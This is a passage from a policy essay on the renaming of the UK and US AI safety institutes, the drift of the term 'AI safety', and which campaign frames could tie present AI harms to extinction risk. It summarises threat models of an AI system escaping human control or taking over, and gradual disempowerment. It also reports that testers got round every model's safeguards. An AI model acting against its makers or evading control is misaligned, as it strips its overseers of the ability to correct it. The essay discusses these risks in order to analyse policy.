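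In the same press release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". In a later statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, also said the focus had been on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile fully with Sunak's remit or the grants on bias. Most likely, testing for severe risks had always been the larger part of the work, and the government dropped a smaller part.

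The new name also misled careful readers about loss of control. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer appeared to focus on AI running amok. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) described the institute's remit as limited to harms with a clear perpetrator, such as fraud and cyber-attacks. Yet Kyle's speech listed research on how AI could undermine human control, and he said that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic". Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) repeated that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

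### The American renamings

Officials most clearly treated safety, fairness and misinformation as one thing in March 2025, when NIST sent its partners a new research agreement. Biometric Update reports that the agreement no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness". According to B&T, which credits *Wired*, NIST had used the earlier agreement to encourage researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth. In the new one, NIST asked them to reduce "ideological biases" and dropped the development of tools to track misinformation.

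In June the Commerce Department turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained about "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". Britain had adopted the word "security" four months earlier to get away from arguments about speech.

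The effort to replace "safety" had begun before Trump returned to office. MacKenzie notes in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* that the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced a bill in late 2024 to call the US institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Obernolte later co-wrote the FRONTIER Act on advanced AI, so people who dislike the term "safety" don't necessarily oppose the work it describes.

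Official accounts of the three renamings show that much of the testing continued.

| Old name | New name | Work that continued |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute, February 2025 | Research on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, ways round a model's safeguards, and loss of human control |
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, June 2025 | Voluntary agreements with developers, and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers |
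| NIST's AI Safety Institute Consortium | Artificial Intelligence Consortium, May 2026 | Some earlier work, within six groups on measurement and evaluation |

The British institute still studies refusals. In his Munich speech, Kyle reported that testers had found ways round the safeguards of every model they examined. Those safeguards include the training and filters that make a chatbot decline a dangerous request. The government had therefore kept in scope a form of content moderation, limited to content that could help someone build a weapon. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the institute's first grant programme after the change, which offered up to £200,000 for research on subjects including misuse and the "oversight and control" of highly capable systems. By 2026 the AI Security Institute described its mission as giving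 governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which fits either name.

### Did the narrowing protect the work or abandon people?

Supporters of a narrower remit can argue that it kept tests for severe risks out of a partisan quarrel. In February 2025 the US institute faced possible job cuts, but four months later it had a new name and a published list of tests to carry out. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written by MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, presented this as a sign that the institute's core mission had survived with support from both parties. The group's president, Brad Carson, had said much the same about Britain: "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on."

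The case looks weaker after the events of 2026. By October, reports referred to a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently CAISI under another name. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Dropping "safety" from its name may have saved the center from closure, but it didn't secure the center's independence.

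Carvao (2025) argued that the American renaming marked a change in priorities, with the government giving up long-term risk reduction and public accountability for innovation, speed and global competitiveness. If that is right, a tactful name could not have protected the old programme for long, because the administration wanted a different programme.

In Britain, the strongest objection came from people who study present harms. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" that the government had cut bias from the remit. He said this could leave a range of harms unaddressed, and it was unclear who would now deal with them. He cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such cases could turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking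 charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

Kyle partly answered this in his letter. He told the committee chair that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance, which means ways to check that a system is trustworthy. But a competition that funds solutions doesn't do the same job as a public body with access to the leading companies' models, and neither would be much help to someone who has lost a benefit payment because of faulty software.

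Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, was worried about the British institute's partnership with defence scientists. She warned that "security" could become a label for superficial checks that clear AI systems for military use before they are ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry. She objected that the government might do security badly, not that it had abandoned people harmed now.

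The narrower remit also didn't satisfy people who thought the institute was too focused on danger. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation said the government should have created an "AI Solutions Institute". Removing bias from the list had met one conservative complaint, but not the complaint that governments worry too much about AI.

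### How far the drift went

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking the public what they think "AI safety" means, or a large analysis of how the press has used the term over the years. We therefore have to judge how its meaning has drifted from officials' actions, headlines, and polls on other questions.

Officials did associate "AI safety" with speech. Kyle would have had no reason to announce that scientists weren't looking into free speech unless he expected people to think they were. The March 2025 agreement at NIST is equally strong evidence. The July 2025 order on "woke AI" in turn applied the language of danger to diversity programmes and related ideas, calling them "an existential threat to reliable AI" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2025).

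Concern about censorship explains only some of the renaming. Vance contrasted safety with opportunity, and NIST said the consortium's new name reflected its wider goals, which include innovation and adoption. Much of the American objection was apparently that "safety" sounded like caution and regulation. Campaigners can explain in a sentence that a bill has nothing to do with speech, but that doesn't answer this objection, because the bill would still restrict AI companies.

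In late 2026, journalists were still using "AI safety" for subjects other than content moderation. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) used the term in its headline to mean the testing of new models, although the body it covered had dropped the word "safety" 17 months before. Three days earlier, Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026) used it in a story about an industry-backed group that wanted more attention to consumer protection. Two headlines are a tiny sample, but they suggest that the term has spread to more subjects instead of moving from one to another.

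Voters don't seem to have turned against the word "safety". Most Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's survey wanted mandatory safety standards, which would be surprising if most conservatives heard "safety" as "censorship". But people know safety standards from cars and food, and they might react differently to "AI safety" as the name of a movement.

The meaning of "AI safety" probably shifted toward content moderation most among politicians, technology workers and people who argue about AI online. An advocate writing to a Republican senator's office has more reason to avoid the term than one speaking at a town meeting.

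### What the substitutes gain and lose

| Term | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Sounds like protection from enemies, which governments of all kinds support | Suggests an attacker, so accidents and loss of control drop out of sight |
| Control | Names the central fear about advanced AI | May sound like government control, and leaves out most present harms |
| Guardrails | Sounds moderate, because a road with guardrails stays open | Developers also use it for chatbot filters |
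| AI notkilleveryoneism | Nobody could mistake it for a filter | Sounds like a joke, and won't fit in a bill or a job title |

"Security" has been tried most thoroughly. To explain its drawback, the Center for AI Policy compared worrying only about misuse to checking an aeroplane's pilot but ignoring the safety of the aeroplane. It also pointed out that Chinese uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, so the distinction that occupied people in London would be hard to express in Chinese. "Security" works well for a campaign about hackers or weapons, but it obscures the main point of one about losing control of AI, as the misreadings of Kyle's announcement show.

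"Guardrails" is popular with politicians, but it has the same problem as "safety", though with less history. It is vague enough to suit nearly anyone. Someone who supports guardrails could mean a ban on dangerous training runs or a chatbot that won't swear. Lori Trahan used the word in December 2026 when she claimed AI regulation for the Democrats, and Meyer used it for Biden's order, including its civil liberties provisions.

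Eliezer Yudkowsky and others adopted the term "AI notkilleveryoneism", half in jest, after "safety" and then "alignment" had come to include teaching chatbots to be polite. The term makes the extinction claim unmistakable to people who already know the argument, but it sounds flippant to everyone else. It also excludes people who fear a lesser disaster, such as an AI system causing a long power cut.

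Campaigners who name "superintelligence" instead now risk being misunderstood too. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that an internal cable extended Trump's preferred term to emails, speeches, websites and job titles. If the public gets used to officials calling ordinary AI "super intelligence", a demand to prohibit superintelligence will sound like a demand to prohibit AI. This change could happen faster than the change in the meaning of "safety", which took years and had no single author, because a president can change official vocabulary in weeks.

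Advocates may not need a label at all. The sentence "Congress should ban these machines until scientists agree they are safe" uses "safe" in its everyday sense, and readers would not think it was about content moderation. The confusion arises mostly when "AI safety" stands alone as the name of a field, a bill or an organisation, and the audience has to guess what it covers.

Researchers could test the labels cheaply by giving everyone the same description of a bill and varying only its title: AI Safety Act, AI Security Act, or AI Control Act. They should ask people to say in their own words what the bill would do before asking whether they support it. Those answers would be more useful than the support figures because they would show how many people expected the "safety" version to regulate what a chatbot can say.

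## Frames that could hold extinction risk and present harms together

A campaign that covers both refused loans and human extinction needs a frame that explains why the two belong together. A better title for a bill can stop people from mistaking it for a speech code, but it doesn't provide that explanation. In 1992 Snow and Benford introduced the term "master frame" for a frame broad enough for several movements to use as their own.

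### What makes a master frame

Most frames cover one group's interests or one set of related problems. Benford and Snow found only a handful with enough scope, inclusivity, flexibility and cultural resonance to work as master frames, including rights, choice, injustice and environmental justice. They also cite Swart's practical criterion that two or more distinct movements must have adopted the frame. By that criterion, a slogan that recruits well for one organisation isn't a master frame unless another movement also adopts it.

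Noonan's study of women's protest in Chile illustrates why inclusive frames matter. The left's master frame of the 1950s and 1960s focused on working-class issues and had no room for feminism. In the 1980s, opponents of the dictatorship adopted a "return to democracy" frame, which feminists could use for their own purposes.

The best-known master frame is probably rights. Oliver and Johnston, in *What a Good Idea! Frames and Ideologies in Social Movement Research*, trace it from the civil rights movement in the American South to campaigns for women, gay people, students and animals. Snow and Benford called it an "elaborated" frame because its ideas, such as equal opportunity, were general enough for other groups to borrow. They described the nuclear freeze as a much more restricted master frame, and Oliver and Johnston doubt that it was a master frame at all. Many organisations could endorse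 its single demand, but a tenants' group couldn't have used it to argue for lower rents.

Environmental justice is closer to what AI campaigners need, because it connects local harms with a global one. According to *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking*, the frame emerged in local campaigns, including some against toxic waste sites, and concerns unequal protection from harms such as pollution and climate change. A family living beside a dump and villagers losing land to the sea can both complain that they suffer more than their share. AI campaigners can't simply copy this frame, because it fits biased loan software, which treats people unequally, but not extinction, which would affect everyone equally.

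A frame can also become dominant for reasons unrelated to its appeal. Valocchi found that the rights frame prevailed in the civil rights movement partly because of who controlled funding, whom political elites favoured and which organisations the authorities repressed. The number of groups using a frame is therefore imperfect evidence that the public likes it.

### Four tests for an AI frame

An AI frame could satisfy Swart's criterion and still make a poor umbrella message. Four tests follow from the problems that such messages run into:

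- One cause: does the frame trace the harms to the same source? Gerhards and Rucht's condition of a plausible connection depends on this.
- One request: does it lead to something Congress could do that would help with all the harms?
- No party: can Democrats and Republicans both use it without sounding like the other side?
- Full weight: does extinction remain as grave as it would be in a message of its own?

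The table applies them to five candidates.

| Frame | One cause | One request | No party | Full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over AI | Partly, but poor on job loss | Nearly | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability of AI companies | Mostly, but poor on job loss | Yes, if it means approval in advance | Mostly | Only with approval in advance |
| Human dignity | Vague, unless the cause is "replacement" | No | Yes, so far | Easily lost |
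| Concentration of power | Partly | No, because remedies conflict | Leans left | Reduced |
| Protection of children | No | No | Yes | No |

### Human control over AI

"Keeping Humans in Charge" is the first of five headings in the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Under it, the signatories agree that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems." This frame could cover both present harms and extinction risk, because both result from people losing the power to overrule a machine. A loan applicant loses a little of that power when they can't get a bank employee to review an automated refusal, while people facing an uncontrollable superintelligence would have lost it entirely.

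Deepfakes fit the "human control" frame less well, because the scammer who makes one fully controls the software. Job loss has the same problem. A sorting robot does exactly what the employer wants, so the warehouse workers' complaint is about which humans are in control. An advocate could stretch "human control" to include giving workers a say, but the message would then be about who has power.

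A message about human control of AI would naturally ask for a way to override it or switch it off. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% of likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch, but the question didn't specify what kind. The institute lists three levels at which a switch could work: access to the specialised hardware that advanced AI needs, restrictions on a model already in use, and the power, network connections and buildings of data centers. None of these would help a loan applicant rejected by an AI system, who needs a bank official with authority to reverse the decision. "A person must be able to overrule AI" covers both cases, but lawmakers would have to write two quite different rules.

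The human control frame does well with voters of both parties. Pollsters for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* compared Trump and Harris voters on human control and four other themes, and neither group had a majority that preferred fast development with minimal regulation on any issue. Age makes more difference than party. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for the off switch was lower among voters under 35, but still high at 74%.

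Advocates can present extinction risk at its full seriousness within this frame, because extinction is the extreme case of the failure the frame describes. They don't have to attach it to a separate complaint.

### Accountability of AI companies

In the accountability frame, the problem is companies that deploy AI without taking responsibility for the results. This frame suits both the Institute for Family Studies, which wants companies to be liable for harming children, and Democrats who promised to hold AI executives to account.

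The most familiar comparison is with product safety law, which includes two remedies. A drug company must convince regulators that a medicine is safe before selling it, while customers can sue the maker of a faulty heater after a fire. Both are popular for AI. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 68% preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs, and 20% preferred a light touch. Toscano and Stone asked which harms should bring major financial penalties, and 70% said yes for giving instructions to a terrorist, 58% for causing a major error in a legal case and 43% for giving a student incorrect study help. People seem willing to apply one principle to harms of very different sizes without regarding them as equally serious.

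Penalties after the event are no use against extinction, so a message that covers both extinction risk and present harms needs to call for approval before sale, though even that may come too late. One principle in the declaration reproduced in *Say No To Reckless AI* would require independent review of highly autonomous systems before they are developed if it isn't obvious that people could control them.

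Job loss is again the exception, because a robot that replaces a worker isn't defective.

The wording matters with both parties. In Engagious's dial tests, conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing about the dangers, but they preferred specific measures to "more regulation." Some liberals feared that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Advocates will probably do better describing the review than praising accountability in general.

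The comparison with ordinary products can also make extinction sound manageable. Regulators can recall a heater after the first few fires, so product safety law can work even when some dangerous products reach the market. Advocates need to add that nobody could recall a superintelligence that had escaped control.

### Human dignity and "pro-human" language

In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV warned of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical (a papal letter setting out Church teaching), *Magnifica Humanitas*. The online campaign group Ekō links to an article about the encyclical from its sign-up page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*.

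"Pro-human" is perhaps the closest thing AI campaigners have to a master frame by Swart's criterion, since labour, religious and AI safety groups have all endorsed the declaration. The Pro-Human AI Coalition counts more than 50 organisations on four continents. However, its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which had written the declaration, and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which had endorsed it. Some of the breadth of support therefore reflects one well-connected network, much as Valocchi's findings would suggest.

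The best evidence on how the public receives this language comes from Toscano and Stone, who showed voters five anonymous quotations about AI in a survey published four months before the encyclical. In the most popular one, Pope Leo asked AI's builders to "cultivate moral discernment" and make systems that reflect justice, solidarity and reverence for life. It won 60% agreement, compared with 44% for the runner-up, by Josh Hawley. Respondents didn't know who had written it, so the result reflects the wording and not the Pope's authority. The quotation is also easy to agree with because it doesn't propose a law. The claim that AI is "dehumanizing" did well in the dial tests too.

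"Replacement" is a more precise frame than dignity, which describes what AI might damage but not the cause. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*, Aguirre calls the movement "an immune response" to Silicon Valley's race to replace humans. The declaration's preamble describes companies replacing people as caregivers and companions, then in most jobs and decisions, and mentions a fringe that would replace humanity. The frame therefore covers a warehouse worker who loses a job to a machine, a child whose best friend is a chatbot, and human extinction. It covers biased loan decisions only if a machine has replaced a loan officer.

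The frame is weakest when it comes to making a specific request, because many different measures could protect dignity. Neither the declaration nor a shorter pledge in *Say No To Reckless AI* settles on one. People who sign the pledge ask governments and companies to safeguard people's dignity, jobs and relationships, hold the big AI companies accountable, and fund technology that makes life better. The pledge omits the prohibition on superintelligence, which appears in the declaration on the same page. Someone who reads only the pledge could sign it without realizing that anyone was worried about extinction.

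So far the language doesn't seem to be associated with either party. "Reverence for life" might remind some American liberals of the campaign against abortion, but the 60% agreement suggests few of them minded.

### Concentration of power

The same declaration can support a much angrier frame. Ekō opens its sign-up page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* with billionaires "racing to see who can conquer AI first" and later complains that AI puts everything at risk to make the rich richer. Some people on the right use this frame too. In the quotation used in the Toscano and Stone survey, Hawley also accused AI of installing "a rich and powerful elite." But after an election in which Democrats ran most of the advertisements against technology companies, many listeners will probably take a speech about billionaires for a Democratic one.

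A few companies making decisions for everybody is a plausible cause of several harms. It explains why workers have no say over automation and why the public has no say over superintelligence, but it explains less of the harm done when a small lender buys bad software.

Some research suggests that a political economy frame helps activists connect causes. Oliver and Johnston describe a study of Vancouver activists in which those who explained injustice through the political economy took part in more movements than those who explained it through identity. These people were already activists, though, and messages about inequality did poorly with the general public in the October 2025 MaxDiff test.

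The main problem is that remedies for one concern can worsen the other. One of the declaration's principles is that there should be no AI monopolies. Breaking up the largest AI companies would spread power more widely, but it could also leave more developers racing each other. Conversely, a single international authority that decided who could train advanced AI might reduce the risk of extinction while giving a few officials enormous power. An advocate can't satisfy both concerns by asking Congress to "stop the concentration of power."

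Blaming greedy billionaires also misrepresents extinction risk, because they would lose their power along with everyone else if an AI system escaped control. A listener who has heard only about greedy owners may conclude that superintelligence would be safe if the government owned it.

### Protection of children

Most people are already wary of AI's effects on children. Toscano and Stone found that 63% of registered voters opposed children having AI friends or companions, and only 8% thought it mostly or totally true that chatbots can be good friends for children. A message about children can also cover work, since 38% of parents worried about how AI would affect their children's job prospects, though more worried about their children's health (51%) or safety from crime (50%).

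Framing AI harms as a threat to children identifies the victims but not what is hurting them, so it doesn't point to one policy for both problems. An age limit for chatbots would do nothing about superintelligence, and today's chatbots would still be available if superintelligence were banned. An advocate can bring in extinction by saying that today's children might not live to grow up, but their parents face the same danger, and mentioning children makes it more upsetting without making it more believable.

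Harm to children works better as an example within another frame than as the frame itself. Aguirre used it this way at the declaration's launch, when he blamed companies first for systems that had harmed children, then for the jobs and power they were about to take. Blaming the companies connected these harms, and the example of children made the first one hard to dismiss.

### How small harms could add up to catastrophe

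All five frames can describe extinction and present harms as separate results of a shared cause. Two academic theories propose a closer connection, in which present harms help bring about the catastrophe.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risk, such as a superintelligence suddenly taking over, with "accumulative" risk, which builds up in four steps:

1. Many AI systems cause limited disruptions, such as fakes, data theft and unemployment.
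2. The effects spread through the links between economies, governments and armed forces.
3. They make each other worse. For example, people who no longer trust the news are harder to reassure in a financial panic.
4. Society becomes less able to repair itself, until a shock it could once have survived causes a collapse it can't reverse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imagined world of 2040, in which automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and years of deepfakes and disinformation prevent people from cooperating to restore order. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars. The deepfakes in this story are part of why recovery fails, whereas in the message sequences described earlier, a present harm serves only as evidence that a larger one is possible.

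One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that earlier civilisations were less connected, so one region's failure didn't bring down the rest. Today's closer connections make a global collapse easier to imagine, but they don't show that nobody would survive or rebuild.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that doesn't need a final shock. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Wages and other pay for labour account for about 60% of US economic output, for instance, and consumer spending for about 70%. The process starts when AI removes this dependence:

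1. Companies that replace people with AI outcompete those that don't.
2. Workers lose their wages and the power to strike, and have less to spend as consumers.
3. Governments that live on taxes from AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens.
4. Companies use their growing wealth to influence laws and culture in favour of more AI.
5. People can no longer influence what happens to them, and eventually may not be able to get food or land.

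Every AI system can do exactly what its owner asked at every stage, and the result still fits the extinction claim, which includes a permanent end to human control.

This theory solves a problem that the five frames mostly don't. Job loss was the hardest harm to connect with extinction, and here it comes first. The group at the union meeting could say:

> Your employer listens to you because the warehouse can't run without you. Governments listen to us partly because they need our work and our taxes. If AI does all the work, the people in charge won't need us any more. We could lose our say over everything, and one day even the means to stay alive.

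This invented message includes no request because a suitable one is hard to find. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their proposals include taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and limiting what AI systems can own, but they expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps because companies and countries would profit from getting around them. Some remedies could also backfire. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains economic leverage over the citizens who are supposed to control it.

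Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both theories show society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In Jedlička's view, their feedback loops only make matters worse, although people throughout history have organised against technologies and changed how others used them. Both papers do discuss resistance, but they give it little chance of success. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens who resist surveillance provoke more of it, and Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might notice the danger and still fail to coordinate. A campaign that repeated these arguments too closely might convince listeners that calling Congress was pointless.

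A more practical objection is that the slow catastrophe and the sudden one need different remedies.

| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | An AI system acts against its makers' wishes | Many obedient systems leave people with no role |
| When governments must act | Before anyone builds or releases the system | Largely after AI is in use |
| Typical remedies | International monitoring, strict rules for development, emergency plans | Monitoring of each sector, taxes on AI revenue, protection of democratic influence |
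| Would making each AI system obey its owner be enough? | Largely | No |

Kasirzadeh accepts this difference and proposes two tiers: central oversight of advanced AI, and a network of bodies that watch for accumulating damage, as financial regulators do. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise addresses gradual risk mostly downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can meet their basic needs. A government could do all of this at once, but an advocate with half a minute to speak would still have to make two requests.

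Honesty is also a concern, because many people who warn about extinction expect a sudden loss of control, perhaps within a few years. If they tell a union that the danger is slow economic decline, they may be choosing a theory they consider secondary because it suits the audience. Union members who later read the advocates' website could feel misled. No published message test seems to have tried either theory on the public.

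### A pause on training

A frame broad enough for everyone may hide disagreement over what to do. Oliver and Johnston point out that both sides of the American abortion conflict use the rights frame, one to defend the fetus's right to life and the other to defend a woman's right to control her own life. A coalition "for rights" that included both sides could hold a rally, but its members would not agree on what law to pass.

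The AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between mandatory safety standards and, roughly, a ban on training any AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe. The standards were preferred by 66%, and 21% chose the ban. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. At least 61% of voters therefore agreed with the principle of control but didn't choose the ban.

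These answers are consistent, because an AI system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But a campaigner who counted the whole 82% as supporters of a pause would lose about three-quarters of them once standards were also an option. The ban did much better against no regulation, winning by 63% to 17%, so many voters evidently see it as a second choice.

People who use the other frames would have their own reasons to hesitate:

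- A supporter of product safety law might object that a pause punishes careful companies for what a careless one might do.
- Parents and unions that joined to protect children or jobs would see no change, because chatbots and robots already in use would stay.
- An opponent of concentrated power would want to know the terms. A halt to all large training runs would preserve the leading company's advantage, while a limit set at the level of today's best model would let its rivals catch up.

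The details of a policy could also win some people back. In dial tests by Engagious, some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, but most of those men supported a binding international agreement. They might accept an international pause even if they rejected a national one.

The declaration postpones some of this argument by calling for a prohibition only on superintelligence, and only until two conditions are met. Someone who wants all frontier training to stop tomorrow and someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away can both sign it, but their disagreement will emerge when Congress has to define "superintelligence."

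Still, movements can share a master frame without making the same demand. Women's groups and gay rights groups both used the language of rights while campaigning for different laws. The test that everyone makes the same request applies to a single message, or to organisations lobbying for a single bill, and is stricter than Swart's criterion. A union could use "people must stay in charge" to demand bargaining over robots, while a group worried about extinction could use the same words to demand a pause. Neither would have to endorse the other's bill or put both harms in one leaflet.

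A shared slogan won't by itself make the union's members worry about extinction. Oliver and Johnston distinguish a master frame, which gives people an angle on a problem, from an ideology, which they have to learn. They describe Brazilian anti-dam campaigners in the 1980s who moved from a frame about land to one about ecology. The change took long discussion and political education because the campaigners were changing their theory of society as well as their vocabulary.

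Politicians can also choose the least demanding way to honour a shared slogan. A senator could vote for a weak off-switch law, announce that people are now in charge of AI, and ignore both the union and the group that wanted a pause. Organisers can prepare for this by showing prospective partners several draft bills before agreeing on a slogan, and asking which ones each partner would support, tolerate or publicly oppose.
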